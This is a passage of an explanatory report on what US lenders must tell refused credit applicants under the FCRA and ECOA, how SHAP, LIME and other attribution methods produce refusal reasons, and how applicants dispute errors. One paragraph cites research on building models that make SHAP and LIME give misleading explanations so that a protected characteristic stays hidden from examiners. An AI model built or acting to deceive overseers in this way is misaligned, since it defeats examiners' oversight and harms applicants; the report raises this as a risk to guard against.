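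| Source | Is it a consumer report? | What Denise can do under the FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau file | Yes | Learn the bureau's name, get a free copy and dispute errors |
| Bank transactions from the data aggregator | Probably, if the aggregator sorted or analyzed them; uncertain if it only passed them on | The same as for the bureau file if they are covered; otherwise, ask the lender for the nature of the information |
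| Device and browsing data from the lender's own website | No | Nothing |
| Social-media-based score from the data company | Very likely, because the company gathered the data and sold the score for a loan decision | Learn the company's name, get a free copy of the data it holds on her and dispute errors; if the lender treats the company as outside the act, ask only for the nature of the information |

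## What must a refused applicant be told, and can a machine-learning model supply true reasons?

Denise has no rights under the FCRA over the device and browsing data that her lender recorded on its own website. She can learn about it only from the notice that ECOA requires, which covers every input. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a section of Regulation B, sets out when this notice is due and what goes in it.

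The lender's 30 days start once it has all the information it normally considers. Denise's lender had everything and decided within a minute, but it can still take a month to write to her. Its letter must state the decision, name the federal agency that oversees the lender, and summarize ECOA's ban on discrimination. It must also either give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If it only tells her she can ask, she has 60 days to do so and the lender has another 30 to reply, so the reasons could arrive four months after the decision.

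Regulation B requires less of lenders in some cases. If the lender had offered Denise $2,000 instead of $5,000 and she had accepted, it would not have had to explain why she couldn't have the rest. If she had ignored the offer, the lender would have had 90 days to send the notice. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give the whole notice orally.

### What counts as a reason

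The reasons must be specific and include the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. A lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score. Denise's lender therefore has to do more than tell her that her estimated risk was above its cut-off.

The CFPB's official comments, *Comment for 1002.9*, set no fixed number of reasons but advise that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. They must include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The comments give the age of the applicant's car as an example.

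This is the closest either law comes to a rule against hiding non-traditional data. If Denise's email provider was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to say so in the letter, even if the reason looks odd.

However, another comment limits how much a lender must explain. The lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Leaving out the direction does little harm when it is obvious. But if Denise's letter listed "time of application" as a reason, she couldn't tell whether she had applied too late at night, too early in the month or too soon after her last application.

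When a lender uses both a model and an employee's judgment, the reasons it gives must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the model neither approves nor refuses her and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, for example, must name the bankruptcy.

Under the comments, a lender also can't give its FCRA disclosures in place of reasons. If it refuses someone because her credit report shows unpaid debts, it has to mention the debts, not just the report. Listing the key factors behind her credit score isn't enough either.

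No comment covers a score that a lender buys from a social media data company, but by the same logic, "information from an outside source" would be too vague for Denise's letter. "Score based on social media accounts" is more defensible, since her lender did use that score as a factor. But it wouldn't tell her what in her accounts had lowered the score, and the lender may not know.

### The two circulars on complex algorithms

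Regulation B's rules on giving reasons for a refusal are much older than machine learning in lending, and some lenders now use models they can't easily explain. The CFPB addressed this in two circulars, which are guidance meant mainly for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defense. In a footnote, the agency said that methods of explaining a model after the fact are approximations, and that it expected lenders to be able to validate them, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". Strictly applied, that expectation could have ruled out some models altogether.

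The agency released the second circular in September 2023. Regulation B includes sample letters with a checklist of common reasons, and a lender with an unusual reason might tick the closest one. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) warned against this and gave examples. If a model refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender thought her profession predicted her future income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The lender would likely have to give details such as the type of business or the goods she bought.

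The CFPB cited the CompuCredit case. Under the agency's interpretation, a company that cut a customer's credit limit because she had paid a marriage counselor would probably have had to tell her that this was the reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB gave general reasons for withdrawing the whole list. It now wanted to issue only guidance that was necessary and reduced compliance costs, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were never binding. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and did not identify a legal mistake in either circular.

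The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars mostly repeated rules from the regulation and its official comments. According to NCLC, the 2026 rewrite of Regulation B left the notice rules unchanged. Another surviving comment, in the Federal Reserve's collection of regulations, applies the act to every method of evaluating credit, "whether performed judgmentally or by use of a credit scoring system".

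| Point | Where it came from | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific and include the principal ones | Regulation B | In force |
| Reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored | Official comment | In force |
| A lender can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one | Official comment | In force |
| Not understanding a model is no defense | 2022 circular | Withdrawn, but the regulation makes no exception for complex models |
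| A lender must be able to validate after-the-fact explanations | 2022 circular | Withdrawn; a court might infer it from the duty to be accurate |
| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague | 2023 circular | Withdrawn; a court would have to decide what "specific" requires |

The loss of the last two points matters most. A lender must still give Denise accurate reasons, but no current federal guidance explains how it should check them or how much detail it must give her about data she didn't know it had.

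### One scorecard, two main reasons

Even with a simple model, a lender can have to choose which principal reasons to give. Marcus Reed, another invented applicant, applies to a lender that uses a points scorecard with four factors. He gets 75 points and needs 95.

The official comments describe two ways to find the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark.

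| Factor | Marcus | Average, all applicants | Marcus's shortfall | Average, applicants who just passed | Marcus's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 30 | 42 | 12 | 35 | 5 |
| Cash flow | 20 | 30 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Browsing | 15 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Bought social score | 10 | 25 | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 75 | 117 | 42 | 96 | 21 |

Compared with all applicants, Marcus lost the most points on his social score, which is 15 below average. Compared with applicants who just passed, he lost the most on browsing, at 10 below average, while his social score is only 4 below. If the lender gives two reasons, it will name his social score and credit history under the first comparison, or his browsing and credit history under the second.

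Both letters would be accurate. Applicants who narrowly passed also tended to have poor social scores, so Marcus's low score hardly distinguishes him from them. They passed mostly because of their browsing data.

The lender could avoid the choice by listing all four factors, since the comments don't require it to rank them. But Marcus would then learn only what is on the scorecard. Real models often have far more than four factors, so the method of comparison determines which ones the applicant learns about.

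The comments accept either comparison, or any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of one of them. This fits awkwardly with the rule that a lender may not leave out a principal reason, because the choice of comparison largely determines which reasons are principal. Suppose Marcus's lender would rather not disclose that it buys social media scores. It could compare him with people who barely passed and name only browsing and credit history. He would then learn about the score only if the lender also sent him an FCRA notice about it. If he sued under ECOA, the lender could argue that it had followed an official interpretation in good faith, which is a complete defense.

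The figures at the start of Denise's case already measure her distance from the average applicant. By that comparison, the reasons for her refusal would be her social media score, her bureau file and her device data, in that order. Her bank data can't be a reason because it improved her chances.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Marcus's lender can find its reasons by subtraction alone, but a lender whose model is made of decision trees needs a feature attribution method to divide the score among the model's inputs.

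The most popular approach uses Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of sharing the gains from cooperation. The software starts with the model's score for a reference applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, and records how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of switching and averages the changes for each input.

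Suppose the reference applicant has a long credit file and applied at noon, while Denise has a short file and applied at one in the morning. The short file alone adds 0.4 to z, the log-odds of default, and the late hour alone adds nothing, but together they add 1.0.

| Order of switching | Credited to the short file | Credited to the late application |
|---|---|---|
| File first, then time | 0.4 | 0.6 |
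| Time first, then file | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to the full 1.0, and they always will, which is one of the method's main attractions. In general, for a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have Denise's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S are switched before i.

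Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software called SHAP either samples some of the orders or, for tree models, uses a shortcut that gives exact values. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes SHAP alongside its main alternative, LIME. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of an application, scores each one with the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights serve as the explanation.

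On a points scorecard, the order of switching doesn't change the result, so Marcus's shortfalls are already Shapley values. Using Shapley values therefore leaves the disagreement unchanged, with his social score still worth 15 points against one reference group and 4 against the other.

### Inputs that overlap

A missed card payment may appear twice in Denise's application, as a late payment in her bureau file and as a late fee in her bank account. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, use a similar case to show how a model's result is attributed to duplicate indicators. The indicator considered first supplies all the information and the second adds none, so averaging over the two orders attributes half to each.

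This can change the reasons given in the letter. If the missed payment accounts for 0.6 of Denise's log-odds, split evenly between two indicators, each gets 0.3. Her phone, at 0.4, would then rank first, although the missed payment mattered more.

The lender can fix this by grouping related inputs before it divides the score. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a person's card balance, credit limit and utilization (the share of the limit in use) as one group. They also do this because utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so switching one of the three without the others would create an applicant who couldn't exist. But an applicant who is told only that "revolving credit" made a large contribution can't tell whether the problem was her balance or her limit.

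The software also needs a value for each input it hasn't switched yet. It can use a fixed reference applicant's value, draw one from people in general, or draw one only from people who resemble the applicant in other ways. With either of the first two methods, the model may have to score combinations that never occur in real life. Drawing from similar people avoids this but creates a legal problem. Suppose the model has access to both signs of the missed payment but ignores the one in the bank data. Because the two are correlated, the software would still attribute part of the score to the bank data. The lender could then name a factor that had no effect on the score, which the official comments don't allow.

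### Who the applicant is compared with

Sudjianto and Burakov also measured how much the choice of comparison matters. They simulated credit bureau records, so they knew the true formula for each person's risk, and trained a tree-based model on these records. The model was almost as accurate as the formula. In each of five runs, they then compared each of 400 declined applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed.

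When the 50 comparison applicants came from everyone who had narrowly passed, late payments were the leading reason for 57% of applicants and revolving credit for 26%. Choosing instead the 50 whom the model's trees treated as most similar to each applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants, although the model and their records stayed the same. The choice of comparison group mattered far more than the model's errors, since replacing the model with the true formula changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

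In the most striking case, the applicant had one seriously overdue account and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. Members of the broad group also used 53% of their limits on average, but only about half had recently been late on a payment, so the overdue account explained the whole gap between the applicant and the group. Everyone in the more similar group had been late too, but they used only 27% of their limits, so revolving credit became the main reason when the applicant was compared with them. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large, and a simulation can't show how often real letters would differ. But both groups consisted of people who had narrowly passed, so a lender could plausibly defend using either for the comparison.

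The same applicant's case shows how little a bare list of factors can convey. His oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of his file was the second-largest reason against him when he was compared with the broad group. This was because Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately made long files riskier for people who used a lot of their credit. A real lender could have put "length of credit history" in his letter without having to add that it was too long, and he would almost certainly have assumed it was too short.

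### A procedure proposed by bank researchers

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose reasons with Shapley values, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Their procedure sorts a model's inputs into factors an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then divides the gap between her score and that of an approved reference applicant among these factors, and names those with the largest shares in the letter. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, asked whether this gives the reasons the law calls for.

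They found good grounds for one part of the procedure, the use of an approved applicant as the reference. A refusal letter explains why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving her, so it makes sense to compare her with someone who was approved. They argue that the best reference is someone close to the cut-off, because the letter should also show the refused applicant where she fell short. The procedure allows this, but the bank's researchers illustrated it with an applicant at a favorable 75th-percentile value on every input. That applicant is well above the cut-off, so the comparison may pick out weaknesses that many successful applicants share. By this argument, Marcus's lender should compare him with people who just passed and list browsing as the first reason.

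Shanklin and colleagues found the treatment of combined effects harder to justify. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when she has both. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the utilization figure alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the utilization figure is wrong, the letter gives her no reason to check it.

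An alternative is to rank each factor by how much the score would improve if only that factor changed, but this fails in the opposite case. If a model penalizes anyone with either a short credit history or high utilization, an applicant with both would still be penalized after fixing one, so this method would list neither as a reason.

Researchers have proposed many tests of whether an explanation is true to a model, but the tests can disagree. Some remove the named factors and check that the score changes. Others keep only the named factors and check that the score stays about the same. Suppose an applicant has a short credit history and high utilization, and the explanation names only utilization. If the model penalizes only the combination, the explanation passes the removal test and fails the other. If either factor is enough for the penalty, it fails the removal test and passes the other.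 Shanklin and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone doesn't determine which test to use, and that whoever chooses one has to justify the choice by the purpose of the explanation.

The paper analyzes a published procedure, not the letters that the bank sent, and it doesn't resolve the problem of combined effects. But it suggests that regulators would have to do more than repeat that reasons must be accurate. They would need to decide whether a principal reason is the factor that contributed most to the refusal or the one whose correction would help the applicant most. The official comments don't specify which.

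### How the methods perform on credit data

Attribution methods tend to agree on roughly which inputs matter, but less on their order. On a widely used German credit dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that different versions of SHAP produced the same ten most important inputs, while LIME's top ten included only six of them. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, tested both methods on a complex model trained on 32,581 consumer loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but their rankings were so loosely related that the agreement could have been chance. A letter usually lists at most four reasons, so the order determines which ones the applicant sees.

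*XALIGN* (2026) reports that two versions of SHAP and LIME sometimes disagree even about whether an input helped or hurt. The methods showed similar patterns for some of the German inputs, including the loan's length and amount and the state of the applicant's checking account. *XALIGN* suggests treating agreement as a sign that an explanation is reliable. This would be a sensible check for lenders, although two methods can also agree because they share an unsuitable comparison group.

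A lender may also get different reasons from the same method after retraining its model. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random numbers the software used. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. Some inputs ranked consistently across the models and others did not, depending on how important they were. Lin and Wang ranked the inputs across all customers, so their results don't show how often an individual's top reasons would change.

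The problem extends beyond SHAP and this dataset. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on models that perform equally well, reports that such models often give conflicting attributions. If the lender switched from one such model to another, Denise could apply twice with identical data, a month apart, and be refused for different reasons. Each letter might accurately describe the model the lender was using at the time.

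Some developers also want to use a language model to turn the attributions into readable sentences. Pratama and Tseng built such a system. They gave a small language model the four main factors and told it whether each had raised or lowered the applicant's risk. In one case they checked, the text would have misled the applicant about three factors, describing them as raising her risk when the attributions showed that they had lowered it.

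This was a single documented case with a model of only 2.7 billion parameters, and the best current models are far more capable. Still, Pratama and Tseng had followed the usual advice to give the model only a few facts and forbid it to add numbers. They conclude that lenders need to check the text after the model writes it. The check is simple, because software can compare each factor in the text with the figures behind it.

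Deliberate deception is a more worrying possibility. Pratama and Tseng cite earlier research showing that someone can build a model that makes both SHAP and LIME give misleading explanations, by exploiting the unrealistic combinations of inputs that these methods feed into it. A lender could in theory use this technique to hide its use of a protected characteristic behind innocent-looking reasons, and an examiner who saw only the letters could not detect it.

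### Models that people can read

Another response is to use models that people can read directly, such as short scorecards or small decision trees, instead of explaining black boxes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for this approach in high-stakes decisions since 2019.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 techniques on several credit datasets, in which ensembles (models that combine many smaller ones) consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. FinRegLab found a smaller gap, about 0.018, between logistic regression and XGBoost on US bureau data.

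Lenders can use the explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft Research developed, instead of going back to logistic regression. It works like a scorecard but can learn curved relationships between each input and the score. The software fits a small tree to one input, updates the remaining errors, and moves on to the next input, going through the full list many times in small steps. This produces a chart for each input. The charts explain an applicant's score exactly because the model calculates it by adding up her readings from all of them.

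*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes these models as about as accurate as XGBoost. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 2023 test with a similar result. Other researchers keep a logistic regression and add a limited number of effects extracted from decision trees.

Pratama and Tseng's results also suggest that extra complexity can bring little practical benefit. Their most elaborate model, which combined five others, caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults in the test data than a well-tuned random forest, a simpler kind of tree model. It reduced the estimated cost of errors by less than 2%. A random forest is itself hard to read, so this doesn't show that a readable model would have done as well. But a lender should have to measure the benefit of a hard-to-explain model before adopting one.

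The evidence therefore favors readable models for ordinary bureau and bank data, where the loss of accuracy is probably small. The evidence for readable models is weaker when the alternative is a model that learns directly from raw transactions, such as Affirm's. A readable model needs a manageable list of meaningful inputs, and these newer models get part of their advantage from working without such a list.

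A readable model would spare the lender some of the work and much of the uncertainty. The lender wouldn't need LIME's approximations, and an examiner could check every figure by hand. But Marcus's scorecard is as readable as a model can be, and it still produced two different main reasons. Explainable boosting machines can also include charts for pairs of inputs, and the lender would have to decide how to divide each pair's effect between the two inputs. Overlapping inputs also remain a problem, because retraining can shift weight from one to the other.

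Even with a readable model, a lender can't explain an input if it doesn't know what went into it. If Denise's lender switched to an explainable boosting machine, it could tell exactly how much her social media score had added to her estimated risk. But it would still have bought that score as a single number, so it would have to ask the data company how the score was calculated, and the company's own model might be a black box.

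## Can a refused applicant correct the data or contest the decision?

Denise has the best chance of changing her result if her bureau file contains a mistake. For example, the card issuer might have reported a payment as late when her bank statement shows that it arrived on time.

### Correcting the late payment

The lender's letter tells Denise which bureau supplied the report, and she has 60 days to ask for a free copy. She finds the late payment and sends the bureau a dispute. The U.S. Code then sets these deadlines:

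| What the bureau must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Send the dispute and her evidence to the card issuer | 5 business days |
| Finish its reinvestigation | 30 days, or 45 if she sends relevant information during that time |
| Send her the result and a revised report | 5 business days after finishing |
| Explain how it checked the item, if she asks | 15 days after her request |

The bureau must consider all relevant information the applicant submits. It can end its investigation early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous, for example because she gave it too little information to investigate. It must then tell her why within five business days of that decision and say what information it needs.

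The card issuer has to investigate too. If it finds a mistake, it must tell the other nationwide bureaus it reported to, so one successful dispute can correct all three files. The bureau can restore a deleted item only if the issuer certifies that the item is complete and accurate, and the bureau must notify the applicant within five business days of restoring it.

Denise can also write directly to the issuer. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681s–2*, she must identify the item, explain what is wrong and enclose the documents the issuer requires. The issuer then has the same time to investigate as a bureau would, though it can reject a repeat of an earlier dispute or one that a credit repair company prepared. She should also dispute the item with the bureau, because otherwise she can't sue the issuer over a poor investigation.

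Correcting the report doesn't reopen her application, so Denise has to apply again. Suppose the late payment had added 0.2 to z, the log-odds of default. Without it, her estimated risk falls from 14.2% to 11.9%, just below the lender's 12% cut-off. The inquiry from her first application could push her estimate back above the cut-off. If the lender took 30 days to write to her, she took ten to get her report and send the dispute, and the bureau used its full 45, she would be reapplying about three months after the refusal.

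### Correcting what the lender recorded

Suppose instead that Denise applied from California at ten in the evening, but the lender's website recorded the time as one in the morning because its clock runs on Eastern time.

This is as clear a factual error as the late payment, but no consumer reporting agency holds the record, so the FCRA's dispute procedure doesn't apply. If the time was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to list it, perhaps as "time of application". Its letter would probably satisfy ECOA, because the lender did score the time it had recorded. Denise would have to guess that the time was wrong. If she did, she could write to the lender, but neither act requires it to show her the log, correct it or score her again.

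She could also complain to the CFPB, which forwards complaints to companies, but this probably wouldn't help her. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), companies closed 86% of the personal loan complaints they received in 2025 with only an explanation, and about 7% with money or some other relief. If the complaint fails and she has no grounds to sue, she can only apply again later or try another lender.

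### Facts, inferences, weights and outcomes

Denise might object to four different things about her refusal, and the two acts treat them very differently.

| What she contests | Her argument | What the acts offer |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact | "I paid on time." | A dispute under the FCRA, if a consumer reporting agency holds the information |
| A wrong inference from true facts | "I applied at night because I work evenings, not because I was desperate." | No procedure for changing the inference |
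| The relevance or weight of a factor | "My email provider shouldn't count against me." | Nothing, unless using the factor is unlawful discrimination |
| The outcome | "Someone should look at this again." | No right to human review or a fresh decision |

The FCRA lets consumers dispute incomplete as well as false information, which helps a little with bad inferences. If a bureau reports a debt but omits that a borrower has since paid it, she can have the entry completed. If the reinvestigation doesn't settle the dispute, she can add a short statement to her file, and the bureau must include it or a summary in later reports that contain the disputed item. A loan officer might read the statement, but a model that takes in balances and payment dates probably has no input for it.

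Congress has occasionally dealt with a misleading inference itself. During the pandemic, many borrowers missed payments with their lender's agreement. Reporting those payments as missed would have been literally true but would have made the borrowers look unreliable, so Congress required furnishers to report such accounts as current if they had been current before the agreement and the borrower kept to its terms. Congress could write this rule because millions of people had the same problem, whereas Denise's evening shifts affect only her.

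Denise can ask the lender to reconsider, but the federal acts don't require it to do so. Experian's *What Is an Adverse Action Letter?* mentions asking for a second look, and says mortgage applicants may be able to pay down some debts and request a rapid rescore. Some state laws and European law go further than the federal acts.

### Disputes about the law

Courts disagree about what counts as an inaccuracy when the facts are clear but their legal effect is not. In *Denan v. Trans Union* (2020), two borrowers told a bureau that their loans from tribal lenders were void under state law. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the bureau did not have to decide whether the debts were valid. In *Gross v. CitiMortgage* (2022), the federal appeals court in San Francisco took a broader view of a furnisher's duties. Arizona law had ended Marshall Gross's liability for a second mortgage after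 a foreclosure, but CitiMortgage kept reporting the debt. The court held that CitiMortgage had to investigate even though the dispute depended on a question of law.

Part of the difference is that a lender knows its own loans better than a bureau does. But appeals courts in New York and Atlanta have since moved away from separating legal disputes from factual ones, and now ask whether someone can objectively and readily verify the alleged mistake. In the Atlanta case, *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations* (2024), two timeshare buyers lost because their claim that they no longer owed money depended on a contested reading of their contracts.

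Denise's late payment would pass that test because a bank record shows the date, but a prediction based on her social media accounts probably would not.

### How often credit reports are wrong

The most careful US study of credit report errors is the FTC's, from 2012. The agency selected 1,001 people to match the public in demographics and credit scores, and a study associate helped each of them check their reports, 2,968 in total.

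In an FTC study of credit reports, one in four consumers found errors that might affect their credit scores, and one in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. Most corrections had little effect on scores. Slightly more than one in ten consumers saw their score change, about one in 20 saw a change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 a change of more than 100. The FTC concluded that 5% of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for products such as car loans and insurance.

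The credit reporting industry preferred a smaller figure from the same research. *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports* states that 2.2% of reports had an error that could change the price of credit. This is consistent with the FTC's 5%, because the FTC was counting people, and most people have three reports. The 5% is more useful to a borrower, since an error in just one report can affect the price she is offered if her lender buys that report.

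More recent figures are higher but less reliable. In Consumer Reports (2024), 44% of participants who successfully checked their reports found at least one error. More than 4,000 people completed the survey, but they had signed up for a project about checking credit reports, and people who suspected a problem were probably more likely to join. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup Improving the Accuracy of Credit Reports* (2024), 11% of those who obtained their reports found it somewhat or extremely hard to do so.

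These figures concern ordinary credit reports. They don't measure errors in social media scores or device records, which few applicants can check.

### What happens after a dispute

In the FTC's study, four out of five people who filed disputes got some change to their report, but they had help finding errors, and a change may not fix everything. The FTC later surveyed 121 participants with unresolved disputes. Thirty-seven now accepted that the original information was right, but 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong, and half of those planned to give up.

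The dispute process can fail even when a consumer has good evidence. ProPublica (2026) reported on Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit score fell by roughly 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing her documents. She tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter in which the loan's account manager said she was not responsible for the debt. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it did not believe she had sent the dispute. She sued in January 2026.

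Staffing may partly explain such replies. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items. If they had handled every item by hand, each worker would have processed nearly 900 per working day, or about one every 30 seconds. TransUnion says it has since added staff, but didn't tell ProPublica how many.

Complaints have also risen sharply. In 2025 the CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting, 5.1 million of them about the three national bureaus. Consumers often complained that bureaus had simply accepted the furnisher's word. But these numbers don't measure how many reports are wrong. One person can complain about up to four companies in a single session, and the CFPB attributes part of the growth to credit repair firms, social media advice and AI tools.

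It is also hard to tell how many complaints led to a correction. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favor in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, which had agreed in January to pay $15 million and reform its dispute process, showed no similar decline. But according to the CFPB, the three bureaus together reported relief in 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024.

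Both accounts can be true, because the total can rise while two of the three companies help a smaller share of people. The CFPB also says companies have been using different definitions of relief, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. Even so, bad complaints alone are unlikely to explain the near-total drop in relief at Experian, since Equifax faced the same surge in complaints.

In February 2026, the CFPB made its complaint process harder to use. According to Banking Dive, consumers must now dispute an error with the credit bureau and wait 45 days before complaining to the CFPB. The CFPB will stop processing a complaint if the credit bureau reports that the consumer skipped this step.

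That gives a lot of weight to the bureaus' own records, which are inconsistent. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), around 90% of consumers said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed a previous dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed one at least as often as consumers reported one. Some consumers may be mistaken, but differences this large probably come more from how the bureaus search their records. If TransUnion failed to find Denise's dispute, her complaint could end there.

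### Do applicants understand the reasons?

Denise also has to understand the lender's letter well enough to know what to dispute. There is little direct evidence on how well applicants understand these letters. In PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions*, a survey of 2,199 cardholders, nearly two-thirds had little or no understanding of how issuers decide on requests for a higher limit. A third of cardholders, and nearly 60% of subprime borrowers, thought at least one decision in the past three years had been unfair. The survey shows widespread confusion, but not whether the letters cause or relieve it.

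Researchers have also tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, such as a balance $900 lower, instead of listing factors. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people who saw counterfactuals generally understood the loan information and explanations less well. The participants were evaluating other people's applications with help from an AI system, so someone reading about her own refusal might do better.

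In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts reviewed explanations from the LORE method, which combine a rule with a suggested change. One expert thought they were "too difficult for a random bank consumer". The experts also found it unclear what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed in a way the explanation didn't suggest. This is common, because by the time Denise has paid down her card, her income and bank balance will have changed too.

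None of this research tested real US refusal letters on people who had received them. A study could do this fairly easily by giving applicants their letters and asking what they would check, what they would change and whether they expected to be approved afterwards.

### Reasons that lead nowhere

An applicant may understand her refusal letter and still find it useless. Researchers use the term "recourse" for a change she could make that would turn a refusal into an approval. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether the explanations lenders commonly produce help people find such a change.

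They gave each factor a responsiveness score, which is the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval:

responsiveness = (possible changes to the factor that lead to approval) / (all possible changes to the factor)

In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor could reduce her loans to two, one or none. The model would approve her with two or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so it scores 1. She can't change her age, so it scores 0.

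They then trained models on three public credit datasets and used SHAP to pick up to four reasons for each refusal. These are the results for XGBoost:

| Dataset | No possible change leads to approval | Only a combination of changes works | One change is enough | SHAP's reasons include such a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit lines | 53.1% | 21.6% | 25.3% | 17.7% |
| German credit | 11.8% | 20.0% | 68.2% | 0.9% |
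| Give Me Credit | 11.5% | 12.5% | 76.0% | 56.7% |

The percentages are shares of refused applicants. For home equity credit lines, the model itself gave more than half of them no way to be approved, so no explanation could have shown them one. In the German data, most could have been approved after a single change, but SHAP identified such a change for only 0.9%. Leaving out factors that nobody can change raised that share to 32.7%, which still covered less than half of the people who had such an option.

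SHAP's reasons may still be accurate despite these results, because a long-standing debt can be the main cause of a refusal even if paying it off wouldn't be enough for approval. ECOA requires the lender to give accurate reasons but doesn't require them to be useful, although Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law's educational purpose includes helping applicants see where they fell short.

A refusal letter that names a useful factor can still mislead the applicant if it leaves out the direction or size of the change needed. In a further test on the Give Me Credit data, one applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, but not at 55%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month, and a change in income alone would have got her approved only if it was a cut of at least $581. A model that would approve her for earning less probably needs fixing.

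Cheon and colleagues would list factors only for people who can get approved by changing one of them. They suggest warning people who need a combination of changes that changing one factor alone may not work. If no change would help, they would withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators. ECOA wouldn't let a lender withhold its reasons from those applicants, and it shouldn't, because someone who can't change the age of her oldest account can still check whether the bureau recorded it correctly. Lenders could use responsiveness scores to add advice to the required reasons, and examiners could use them to find models that leave many applicants with no way to qualify.

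*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies explanations of refused benefits and other requests, warns that an applicant who is told only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and be refused again. It recommends giving every reason or at least saying that there are others. Saying that there are others would suit credit letters well, since the CFPB advises against listing more than four reasons.

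### Gaming, finality and competition

Lenders have good reasons not to tell applicants how to get approved, because applicants can change some signals, such as the phone they use, without becoming more likely to repay.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model what happens when many applicants do this. In the simplest case, where changing one factor doesn't affect any others, the recommended amount of change is

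a = κw / 2C

Here w is the factor's weight in the lender's model, C is how hard the factor is to change, and κ is how strongly people respond. Suppose paying down debt and opening dummy card accounts have the same weight, but paying down debt is four times as hard. Applicants would then make a change in dummy accounts four times as large as their change in debt. The lender's predictions get worse, so it retrains the model, and the old advice stops working.

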